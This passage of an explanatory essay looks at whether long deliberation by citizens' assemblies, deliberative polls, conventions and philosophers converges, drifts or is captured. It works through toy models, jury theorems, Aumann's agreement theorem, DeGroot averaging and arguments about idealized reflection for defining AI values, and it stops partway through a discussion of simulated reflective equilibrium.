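# How often extended deliberation converges, drifts or is captured

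## What convergence, drift and capture mean in deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons and evidence for competing answers and are open to changing their minds. Philosophers and democratic theorists have long asked whether people would judge better if they could deliberate for years under good conditions. The question has recently become practical because some proposals would define the values of AI systems as whatever people would endorse after very long deliberation. If long deliberation wanders, or if somebody can steer it, the AI systems would end up with the resulting values.

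A full-consideration judgment is the judgment a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody has ever reached one, so anyone who wants to use this ideal needs an idealization procedure, a rule for whose reflection counts, under what conditions and for how long. The choice of rule matters a great deal if different rules would lead to different judgments.

Some people expect convergence, in which better arguments win and groups that start far apart finish close together and nearer the truth. Others expect drift, which is change over time that better reasons or evidence do not explain and that a second attempt would not repeat. Drift might come from who happened to speak first, or from which expert was good at giving examples. More suspicious people expect capture, in which an interested party sets the outcome by controlling the members, the agenda, the information, the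 rules or the use of the result.

Capture doesn't require cheating. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, a White House website let anyone post questions for the president and vote on which he should answer. More than 92,000 people posted questions, and the site received about 3.6 million votes. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalizing marijuana, and Spada's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* points to a campaign by NORML, a group that lobbies for legalization. This was a vote and hardly a deliberation, but an organised minority can capture a deliberation in the same way, by turning up in such numbers that it becomes the membership.

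### The bodies that deliberate

No one has run the ideal experiment, so the evidence comes from groups that deliberate for their own purposes. Many are minipublics, which are groups of citizens, chosen wholly or partly by lot, who study and discuss a public question. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such processes in 28 of the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants.

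A deliberative poll is a minipublic whose members answer the same private questionnaire before and after discussion and need not reach a joint decision. In between, they read balanced briefing papers, talk in small moderated groups and question competing experts and politicians, usually over one weekend. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* puts the number held so far at over 150. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* reports that the polls in the OECD's 2020 collection averaged 226 people and 1.6 days.

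A citizens' assembly is a minipublic that meets over several sessions and agrees on recommendations. On average, 90 people meet for 18.8 days spread over 47 weeks. These averages come from only six assemblies, all in Canada and Ireland, and the smallest had 36 members.

Constitutional conventions, which write or rewrite a country's basic law, mostly consist of elected delegates and vary widely in size and duration. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* gives 25 members and four months for Iceland's recent one, 55 members for Philadelphia in 1787, and around 1,200 members and more than two years for France in 1789, where an American observer complained of constant "hollowing and bawling". India's assembly had between 200 and 300 members and took more than three years. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) dated 148 constitution-making processes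 since 1789 and found an average length of 16 months and a median of 10. Neither extreme is an encouraging example of deliberation. Myanmar's 2008 constitution took 17 years, mostly in secret and under military rule, while American occupation officials drafted the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in little more than a week.

Learned communities and churches deliberate on a different scale. A learned community, such as the world's physicists or its moral philosophers, consists of people who study shared questions and answer one another in print. Its thousands of members come and go, it has no deadline, and its disputes last for decades. A church may call a council for a few years (the Second Vatican Council brought together more than two thousand Catholic bishops between 1962 and 1965), but its teaching usually changes over centuries.

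### Four properties that people run together

A run is one complete deliberation by one group on one question, from first meeting to final judgment. "They reached agreement" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Agreement within a run means that the members of one group end closer together than they began. Opinion can shift a long way without this happening. In a Hungarian deliberative poll of 2008, the share agreeing that the market should be as open as possible rose from 36 to 51 per cent, which turned a fairly clear majority into an almost even split. In Sofia in 2007, the share who wanted the Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent, so on that item the group did draw together. Group polarization means that the average view of a group moves further toward the side on which it began. A London poll of 2010 appears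 to fit this definition, since 62 per cent wanted to scrap plans for a national identity card before the weekend and 72 per cent did afterwards. Members may have followed the majority, or the better arguments may have been on that side, but the two percentages are not enough to show which.

Convergence across runs means that separate groups, given the same question, reach the same answer. One group's conclusion can show what people in general would think on reflection only if a second group would have reached much the same conclusion. Stanford University relies on this when it describes the changes in a deliberative poll as "the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement. Spada uses the example of a vaccine trial to argue that similar groups that go through an identical process should produce similar output.

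Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, treat each minipublic as one cluster in a randomized trial, with quirks of its own that adding more members doesn't remove. Estimating what a whole population would decide if it deliberated would therefore require drawing a large representative sample, dividing it into several independent minipublics and combining their results. Spada and Peixoto know of no one who has done this.

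Groups can also differ before deliberation begins. The median minipublic in the OECD's database has 40 members. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60 per cent of a population favours a policy, most random groups of 40 will contain between 45 and 75 per cent supporters. Two groups drawn at random from the same population can therefore start with majorities on opposite sides. This difference matters if deliberation is path-dependent, meaning that a group's final position depends on its starting position or on the order in which considerations come up.

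An answer is stable over time if the same people, or their successors, would still give it years later. A questionnaire given as the deliberation ends cannot show this. Stability in one group is also little evidence of what another group would answer. Catholics and Protestants, for example, have held opposite views on the authority of the pope for centuries.

Accuracy is whether the answer is right, and a group can agree on a wrong answer. Nearly every American criminal court has long required jurors to be unanimous before they convict, yet DNA testing has cleared hundreds of people whom juries had found guilty. Agreement within a group also differs from convergence between groups. Suppose two juries watch the same recording of a trial, and one votes unanimously to convict while the other votes unanimously to acquit. Each jury agrees internally, but the two have not converged, and at least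 one has misjudged whether the evidence proves guilt. Questions of value have no test comparable to DNA evidence, and people disagree about what would count as improvement.

### A toy model

A simple equation helps to keep the possibilities apart. Put a group's view on a numerical scale and let it change in steps, say one for each day of meetings:

next view = m + k × (current view − m) + chance

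Here m is the point toward which discussion pulls the group, k is the fraction of the distance to m that remains after each step, and chance stands for everything accidental. This is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real assembly.

If m = 0 and k = 0.9, a group that starts at 20 moves, leaving chance aside, to 18, then to 16.2, and is near 7 after ten steps. A group that starts at −20 approaches 0 in the same way from the other side. So if k is below 1 and every run has the same m, the runs converge, and the starting point eventually stops mattering. Because of chance, they don't end up at exactly the same position. If the chance steps have a standard deviation of 1, each step multiplies the existing variance by k² and adds 1. The variance therefore settles at 1/(1 − k²), or about 5.3, which is a standard deviation of about 2.3 between runs.

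In drift, k = 1, so m drops out of the equation. Each view is the previous view plus a random change, and these changes accumulate. If groups all start at the same point, the spread between them reaches 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 400, and it keeps growing without limit.

If k stays at 0.9 but an outsider chooses m, perhaps by picking the experts and writing the briefing papers, the spread is still 2.3 because the arithmetic is the same. Captured deliberation can therefore pass a test of convergence as easily as deliberation that wasn't captured. An observer can't detect the capture from the final answers alone and would need evidence of how m was chosen.

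If m differs from run to run, say because each group's opening majority sets it, each group settles in a different place and stays there. The outcome is then path-dependent, even though every group is perfectly stable. If k is above 1, a group that starts on one side of m keeps moving further out on that side, which is a crude model of group polarization.

Real opinions do not sit on a single line, and new evidence can move m mid-run. Even so, the model implies that convergence and drift are hard to tell apart in short runs. After four steps, the spread is about 1.7 with convergence (k = 0.9) and 2.0 with drift (k = 1), a difference that would take a great many groups to detect. After a hundred steps, it is 2.3 with convergence and 10 with drift.

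### Why "how often" is hard to answer

Most real deliberation stops early. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that the average process in the OECD's 2020 data met for 3.7 full days over 6.6 weeks. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends at least four days for informed recommendations. The political scientist Robert Dahl imagined perhaps a thousand citizens deliberating for a year when he proposed the "minipopulus", the forerunner of these processes. Recruitment also falls short of the ideal. Among the cases that report a figure, Spada and Peixoto find that a median of 4 per cent of the people contacted agree to take part.

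No real body, then, has met ideal conditions, so a defender of deliberation can easily blame any bad result on the conditions. Sometimes that is fair, but Spada and Ryan, in *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation*, warn against deciding afterwards that a failure "wasn't really deliberation". Counting only the successes as deliberation would make its success rate 100 per cent by definition.

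Published studies also favour successes. Spada and Ryan found 151 empirical articles on deliberation in ten years of seven political science journals. About 64 per cent presented best practices. Only seven articles studied a case that their own authors considered a failure or close to one, and none of these appeared in the field's top five journals. One of the two did the coding, and not blind, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain. They attribute part of it to incentives, since firms that run these events want academic endorsement, and confidentiality agreements for the researchers who study them are becoming common. Replication is also rare. *Opening Up?* (Muradova, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) coded 1,099 empirical articles on democratic innovations, a category that also includes referendums and participatory budgeting, and found that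 fewer than 1 per cent repeated an earlier study.

Even careful counts lack a lot of data. Česnulaitytė writes in *Key trends* that the OECD's country figures cover only the cases it collected, not all the cases in a country. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data on what governments did with the recommendations for only 55 of the 289 processes in the collection. In 76 per cent of those 55, authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. Across all 289, that share could be anywhere from about 15 to about 95 per cent, depending on what happened in the unrecorded cases. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė ask for more data before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

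The selection is more severe for constitutions. The 16-month average from Ginsburg and colleagues comes from a sample of completed constitutions, so it leaves out every convention that broke up without a text. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, keeps a database of constitution-building in fragile and conflict-affected countries, but includes only processes that ended with a constitution adopted, amended or restored. Such a rule may exclude many processes. Zulueta-Fülscher (2023) estimates in *How Constitution-Making Fails and What We Can Learn from It*, a paper for the same organisation, that about 20 large reform processes take place worldwide in any given year. Only eight produced a new or fundamentally amended constitution between 2018 and 2023. All eight were unilateral rather than negotiated, so a study of only the constitutions finished in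 those years would cover the cases most open to capture. Verdugo and Prieto (2023), in *¿Cómo pueden fracasar los procesos constituyentes?*, likewise criticise the scholarly literature for mostly examining successes.

Another obstacle, which better record-keeping would not remove, is that only short deliberations can be repeated. World Wide Views, a one-day format for global environmental questions, has run just four processes, across 150 panels. Deliberations long enough to distinguish convergence from drift have each happened only once, and nobody can rerun the history of physics or of the Catholic Church from a different starting point. The nearest substitutes arose by accident, such as scholars who worked on the same problem without contact, or churches that separated early and later faced the same question.

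## The case that longer deliberation brings better and shared judgments

Optimists start by observing that most people know little about most public questions and have rarely heard the best case against their own opinion. Discussion should help with both, and more discussion should help more. The full optimistic claim, which is much stronger, is that separate groups would converge given enough time and fair conditions.

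The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of fair conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his ideal as an inclusive, critical discussion among equals who cooperate to reach an understanding, free of social and economic pressure. In a passage that the Heritage Foundation's *Morality and Modernity* quotes in the course of a critique, Habermas wants public discussion to "eliminate all force other than that of the better argument". If nobody in the room can bully, bribe or outrank anybody else, only reasons are left to change people's minds. (Charm would presumably have to go too.)

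Habermas holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in an ideal discussion. He therefore doesn't need moral facts that exist before anyone starts talking. People in a real meeting can still get things wrong by agreeing on something that participants in the ideal discussion would reject. Agreement might also change behaviour less than one would hope. Habermas (1998) concedes that moral insight has only "the weak force of epistemic reasons" and that people who know what is right may fail to do it.

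Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, set a less demanding standard for deliberation and try to measure it. For them, a discussion is deliberative to the extent that it is informed, balanced and civil, and that participants consider arguments on their merits and hear every view that a significant part of the population holds. Philosophers often imagine what people would choose under ideal conditions, but small changes in those conditions can lead to very different principles. Fishkin and Luskin would rather use deliberative polls to find out what people would think if they "thought, knew, and talked more about the issues".

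The result shows which way people move in a few days, but we can infer little from it about where they would stop, so it is still not a full-consideration judgment. In the toy equation above, a first step from 20 to 18 fits an end point of 0 (with k = 0.9) and an end point of 16 (with k = 0.5) equally well.

### How talking could improve judgment

The simplest way deliberation can improve judgment is by letting a group pool what its members know. In *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, Mercier and Landemore (2012) describe an experiment in which people answered questions about the leading causes of death in the United States, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and nearly a third of them beat their best member. Many of the better answers lay outside the range of the members' original guesses, so averaging those guesses could not have produced them. Mercier and Landemore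 also cite a study of more than 200 project teams, 97 per cent of which outperformed their best member. A team can do this without a brilliant argument if its members know different things.

Discussion can also correct factual errors if someone present knows the facts. In a 1999 Australian deliberative poll on becoming a republic, the share of participants who knew how a prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16 to 73 per cent. Fishkin and Luskin report that the participants who know the most at the end of a poll generally account for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion. This is consistent with the optimistic view of deliberation, although the people who learn most may differ from the rest in other ways.

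Other people are also good at noticing when someone's beliefs don't fit together. *The Enigma of Reason* (Stafford, 2017) describes a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. People working alone get such a puzzle right about 10 per cent of the time, and groups about 80 per cent, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2011).

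Everyone in these groups saw the same cards, so the gain must have come from argument. A single clever member can't explain all of the gain. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, a group needs about 15 members for an 80 per cent chance of including a solver. Smaller groups must sometimes have worked out the answer together.

Inconsistent values are harder to repair than inconsistent logic. Fishkin and Luskin find that participants' policy views fit their values and factual beliefs more closely after a deliberative poll than before it, which is some improvement. But suppose someone thinks it wrong to make animals suffer for trivial reasons and also eats factory-farmed chicken because it tastes good. She can become consistent by giving up the chicken or by weakening the principle, so two groups could each become perfectly consistent and end up further apart.

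The remaining mechanism is the need to justify oneself to people who disagree. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people think the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5, and then find reasons to stick with their answer. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that people reason badly alone because reasoning evolved for argument, not private reflection. On this argumentative theory of reasoning, our ancestors benefited from being able to persuade listeners who didn't simply trust them and to tell when a speaker's reasons were good.

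The theory predicts a difference between making arguments and judging them. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier describes people as biased and lazy when they make arguments, but demanding and fairly objective when they judge other people's. Speakers gain little by listing objections to their own views, and it is less work to wait and see which ones somebody raises. Listeners don't want to be fooled by bad reasons, but they also want to find out if they are wrong. Two people who disagree can therefore check each other's arguments better than either would check their own. On the bat-and-ball problem, a single member with the right answer nearly always persuades the rest of the group.

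The evolutionary story could be false even if this pattern is real. The pattern matters more for deliberation, and it depends on three conditions. Members have to disagree, since a group that already agrees tends to accumulate arguments for its view without examining them closely. They also have to be able to respond to each other's arguments, and they need some shared incentive to get the answer right, which a lobbyist working for a client may not have.

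Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* lists similar conditions: people think more carefully when they will have to explain themselves in public, when they believe the outcome matters and when the group contains a range of perspectives. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda for the related idea that people try harder to be accurate, and not just to defend their side, when they must share their reasons. But Rethink Priorities also quotes the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, who argue that real deliberation can inflame emotions, widen differences in power and lead to worse decisions than no deliberation. Optimists can credibly blame such failures on poor conditions only if they specified the necessary conditions beforehand.

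### The arithmetic of large groups

Optimists also cite a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it. Suppose also that the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Then the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows, if the number of voters is kept odd to avoid ties.

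Take 101 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time. The chance that exactly j of them are right is

C(101, j) × 0.55^j × 0.45^(101 − j)

where C(101, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of 101. Adding this up from j = 51 to j = 101 gives about 84 per cent. On average 55.55 of the voters are right, with a standard deviation of 5, so a wrong majority takes bad luck of about one standard deviation. The same arithmetic can work against a group. If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time.

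Real votes are rarely independent, and a secret ballot does not make them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another may still have relied on the same misleading witness. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines this kind of dependence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, every juror hears about the hair. In the model, as the jury grows, its verdict approaches the best possible reading of the evidence, and its chance of being right approaches the chance that this reading is true.

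For example, if the shared evidence points to the right answer 80 per cent of the time and each voter reads it correctly 58.3 per cent of the time, each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time. That figure includes the times when a voter misreads misleading evidence and gets the right answer by accident.

| Number of voters | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, shared evidence |
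|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 77% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 80% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

Adding voters cannot raise the last column above 80 per cent, and neither would more days of discussion unless the group used them to find new evidence. Two separate juries of 1,001 that saw the same evidence would almost always return the same verdict, but one time in five they would both be wrong. Convergence across runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when all the runs rely on the same experts and documents.

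According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems, sharing sources gives each member of a group more to go on, but also makes the basis of their judgments more similar. Suppose that discussion among 101 voters raises each voter's chance of being right from 55 to 60 per cent. If their errors stay independent, the majority will be right 98 per cent of the time. If they all end up voting alike, the group will be right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if they had voted without discussion.

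### Why honest people might have to agree

Condorcet's theorem is about accuracy, but the game theorist Robert Aumann proved one about agreement in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It applies to two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before any evidence comes in, and then each update on private information. If their resulting estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

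Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has had, one exchange may not be enough to reach agreement, but they can keep announcing revised figures until the figures match. Their shared estimate of 1/2 would still be poor if the coin actually lands heads nine times in ten.

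The proof starts with P, the narrowest event that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's estimate is q₁ in every situation that P allows, so q₁ must also be the probability of the event they are estimating, given P alone. The same reasoning applies to the second person's estimate, q₂. Since they share a prior, that event has only one probability given P, so q₁ = q₂.

Real groups usually lack common knowledge of one another's estimates. The final questionnaire in a deliberative poll, for instance, is private. Knowing each other's estimates isn't enough to make people agree. Aumann gives an example in which one person's estimate is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, but neither has a reason to change their own because the second person can't be sure that the first knows the second's estimate.

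It is hard to tell whether a group has a common prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But Aumann grants that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily". Their priors may differ, or each may suspect the other of bias.

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds further assumptions in the proof. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates it by the standard rule, that they update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman shows that relaxing any one of these assumptions can let people with a common prior keep disagreeing openly. Familiar examples of open disagreement include scientists who have argued in person and in print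 for decades, and jurors who have sincerely debated a verdict.

Long deliberation could supply some of what is missing. People who meet for a year learn what the others think and may come to trust them. But it is much less clear how the meetings would give them a common prior if they didn't start with one.

### From facts to values

Most of the experiments above use questions with checkable answers. Mercier and Landemore apply their theory to any question with better and worse answers, including moral ones. But they can't check the answers from citizens' discussions of policy, so they rely on a general consensus among observers that the participants reached better-informed beliefs and convincing conclusions. This consensus is weak evidence, because observers who share the participants' assumptions would probably approve of their mistakes.

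Moral realists think that moral questions have right answers that do not depend on what anyone believes. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would hold similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. If people have some ability to recognise moral truths, and ignorance, confusion and bias interfere with it, then removing that interference should lead everyone to similar moral beliefs. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a similar view and takes the historical spread of liberal values as evidence for it.

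This argument assumes both that moral truths exist and that people can discover them. If they exist but people can't discover them, there is no reason to expect convergence. People could also converge without moral truths if their psychology is similar enough. Parfit's condition about distorting influences also requires a way to identify bias without relying on the conclusion a person reached. Otherwise, a realist could call everyone who still disagrees biased, and no amount of disagreement would count against the prediction of convergence.

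Optimists have another reply that doesn't depend on realism, which is that much moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. People who argue over the death penalty often disagree about whether it deters murder, and those who argue over boiling lobsters may disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Other people disagree because they are answering different questions without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems gives the example of a presidential election, where some voters may be judging which candidate would best promote the public good and others which would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Patient discussion could clear up all of these disputes without settling any question of value.

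Resolving factual disagreements can produce some of the agreement that optimists expect from deliberation. Suppose a group of 100 splits evenly over the death penalty, and 30 of its 50 supporters favour it only because they think it deters murder. Convincing evidence that it doesn't would leave 20 in favour and 80 against. The remaining 20 think murderers deserve to die, a belief that crime statistics can't confirm or refute. Facts can resolve even less of the disagreement over abortion, since two people can agree about every detail of embryology and still disagree about when a fetus acquires a right to life.

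Facts can also divide people who used to agree. Some of the 50 opponents may object only because they think the death penalty doesn't deter crime, while others think the state should never kill a prisoner. Evidence of deterrence would split them. Better information reliably produces agreement only among people who already give the facts similar weight. Some people also choose their facts to suit their values. A supporter who believes in deterrence only because she favours the death penalty will probably find another argument when that one fails.

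So the factual reply works well for disputes about means but poorly for disputes about what matters. To explain why the second kind would converge, an optimist needs something more, such as Parfit's claim about moral insight, Habermas's ideal discussion or a good deal of shared human nature.

### What the optimists should expect to see

If longer deliberation brings better and shared judgments, groups that begin with opposite majorities should finish closer together than they began. As deliberation gets longer, the gap should keep shrinking, and the order in which the experts speak should matter less. Groups should converge soonest on questions with checkable answers.

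The argumentative theory also predicts that mixed groups will improve more than like-minded ones, and that people who only read the briefing papers will change their views less than people who also discuss them. A minority with better arguments should often win. Members who change their minds should be able to say what persuaded them, and should still find it persuasive months later.

Optimists make different predictions about questions of value. If discussion resolves only the factual part of moral disagreement, the disagreement should shrink as members come to accept the same facts, then level off. Parfit's claim implies that careful reflection would reduce it further. If a group agreed on the facts, argued carefully for years and remained just as divided, that would count against his claim, unless someone could identify a bias that kept the group divided.

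## The case that the outcome depends on where deliberation starts

A group can agree completely by blending its members' first impressions. Another group, with different first impressions or a different person whom everybody admires, will agree on something else. So agreement alone doesn't show that good reasons have won, though optimists tend to treat it as a sign that they have.

### Agreement by averaging

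The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) described a simple process of this kind. Each member of a group states an opinion as a number, such as the probability that a dam will fail. In every round, each member replaces their number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers. The weights are fixed and represent how much each member trusts each person, including themselves.

Suppose three people start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All of them give half the weight to the third person and a quarter to each of the others, so each calculates

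0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.575

and they agree after one round. If they all give the half to the first person instead, they settle at 0.425. Each group is unanimous, yet one thinks the dam will probably fail and the other thinks it probably won't. Both had exactly the same opinions to work with.

Agreement takes longer when people differ in whom they trust. Suppose the third person is stubborn and gives a weight of 0.8 to her own view and 0.1 to each of the others', while the other two weigh all three views equally. The first two move to 0.5 after one round, 0.57 after two and 0.60 after three. The third moves down to 0.71, then 0.67, then 0.65. All three approach 0.63, which is higher than the average of their starting views, 0.5.

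Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, explains that the starting opinions and the weights are all anyone needs to calculate the final consensus. It equals

s₁ × 0.2 + s₂ × 0.5 + s₃ × 0.8

where each s is one person's share of the influence and the shares add up to 1. To find a person's share, multiply the weight that each member gives her by that member's own share, then add up the results. The stubborn member has a share of 0.625 and the others have 0.1875 each. She gained most of her influence by not listening, which will surprise nobody who has sat on a committee.

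Averaging can still lead to the truth. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* (Golub and Jackson 2007) studies large societies whose members average in this way. If first opinions are the truth plus independent errors, the errors cancel out as the society grows, provided that even the most influential member's share of the influence shrinks toward zero. If half of all trust always goes to one person, her error remains in the group's final opinion, however large the society. The result also assumes that first opinions are rough measurements of some fact. This assumption is reasonable for questions about a dam, but much less obvious for the relative importance of liberty and equality.

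### A hundred miles of reflection

DeGroot's model leaves out new arguments, which could bring real deliberators together or drive them apart. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, published by the research group Forethought, that many people he talks to expect new arguments to bring people together. Some even think that a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of ending up close to the best possible one. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, argues against these views.

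People with very different moral views already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people can agree on these things without agreeing about what matters in the end, because they are useful for almost any goal. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both want to cure malaria. But if they could redesign minds, the first might create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might think this a waste.

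People may also agree now because they have reflected so little. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk 10 metres can't be more than 20 metres apart, but we can infer almost nothing from this about where they will be after 100 miles. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill model each person's reflection as an independent random walk on a flat surface. The expected distance between two walkers then grows with the square root of time. One hundred miles is about 16,000 times as far as 10 metres, so walkers who kept to straight lines would end up about 16,000 times as far apart, while random walkers would end up about 127 times as far apart on average.

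This is the drift case of the toy equation, in which k = 1 and nothing pulls the walkers toward a common point. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume there is no pull when they choose a random walk, so the picture can't be evidence that there is none. It does show that present agreement is poor evidence against drift. They also treat past moral progress as weak evidence against drift, partly because people judge the past by the values it happened to produce.

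### Free parameters

Their other argument is that a complete moral view has to answer many separate questions. They call these questions "free parameters" because, if there are no moral truths independent of what people think, nothing seems to force everyone toward the same answers. Two people who become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. People with other moral views must also decide whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and exactly how fast the value of a good falls as there is more of it.

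Small chances of disagreement add up. If two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they have about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of agreeing on all 20.

The starting point matters more when the agreement must be more exact. Moorhouse and MacAskill work from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even a small remaining disagreement could lose much of that value. A citizens' assembly on hospital funding has a much easier task, because its members can disagree about the nature of happiness and still want the same number of nurses.

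The idealization procedure also has free parameters. Someone has to decide how to resolve conflicts among a person's preferences, how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the person is willing to move from her present views. If each person settles these questions by her present preferences, two people who start with different preferences will also use different methods. An objectively correct method would solve the problem, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that someone who rejects objective moral truths has any reason to believe one exists.

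Perhaps people just aren't clever enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the human brain is barely capable of philosophy, in which case AI systems far more intelligent than people might settle what people could not. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such systems could clear up factual disagreements and plain errors of reasoning. They also imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of simulated years, from different starting points and by different methods. (That would finally be a proper test of convergence across runs.)

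They still don't expect everyone to arrive at the same view. People with different intuitions and methods could diverge without making any mistakes, and they might consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. Many would probably choose advisers as politicians do, to help carry out their worldview rather than question it. Others might hear the result of the deliberation and ignore it. For example, a man who learns that after endless reflection he would no longer favour his partner over strangers may still buy his partner a birthday present.

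Some readers of the essay replied that, after reflection, they would want other people's wishes to be fulfilled, which would bring everyone's aims closer together. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever. The comparison is a little unfair, since plenty of adults already want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. But nobody knows whether they would still want this after a million years of thought.

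### What full information would do to a person

Philosophers had found a similar problem with a simpler idea, that what is good for someone is whatever she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This is close to a full-consideration judgment, and it seems like it should give one answer because there is only one set of facts.

J. David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same fact can be presented in many ways. A patient can learn the risk of an operation from a percentage, a diagram or a film of somebody dying. All three can be accurate, yet they may leave her wanting different things. So telling her everything doesn't determine what she will want unless someone also chooses how to tell her.

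In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asked how one person could know what every life open to her would be like. A description may not be enough, so she might have to try out the lives one after another. But growing up in an Amish community may feel the way it does partly because one doesn't know other ways of life from the inside, and she can't experience that after twenty years as a city lawyer. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But nobody knows how a person would react to the shock of recovering them, or why that reaction should decide what is good for her.

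Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that experience changes the person who has it. Someone who has lived all the lives open to her may have a new character and new concerns, and different experiences could have made her someone else. Her original self can reasonably ask why this new person's preferences should have authority over her.

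Joe Carlsmith, on whom Moorhouse and MacAskill draw, imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. It may have discovered something precious or gone mad, and Carlsmith sees no neutral way to tell. If he uses his present attitudes to choose an idealization procedure, he may choose badly. If he chooses the procedure his idealized self would choose, he first needs to know which idealized self to ask, because if a procedure turned him into a fanatic, he would probably approve of it afterward.

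These objections are strongest against unlimited reflection. They don't give anyone much reason to refuse an afternoon with a good briefing paper.

### Simulated philosophers

Computer models of reflective equilibrium allow a more direct test of whether starting points matter. In reflective equilibrium, a person alternately adjusts their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of this method in 2021, and Freivogel (2023) ran it from thousands of starting points in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*

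A simulated reasoner accepts, rejects or leaves open each sentence in a small pool, where some sentences imply others. She looks for the theory that best suits her judgments, then for the judgments that best suit the theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. She stops at what mathematicians call a fixed point. In Freivogel's main runs, "best" means the highest score on

0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

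Account measures how well the theory's implications match her judgments. Systematicity measures how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles, and faithfulness measures how closely she keeps to her first judgments.

In one example, a reasoner starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. She considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It fits the first and third judgments but not the second. If she gives the principle enough weight, she adopts it and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Someone else might keep all three judgments and look for a subtler principle.

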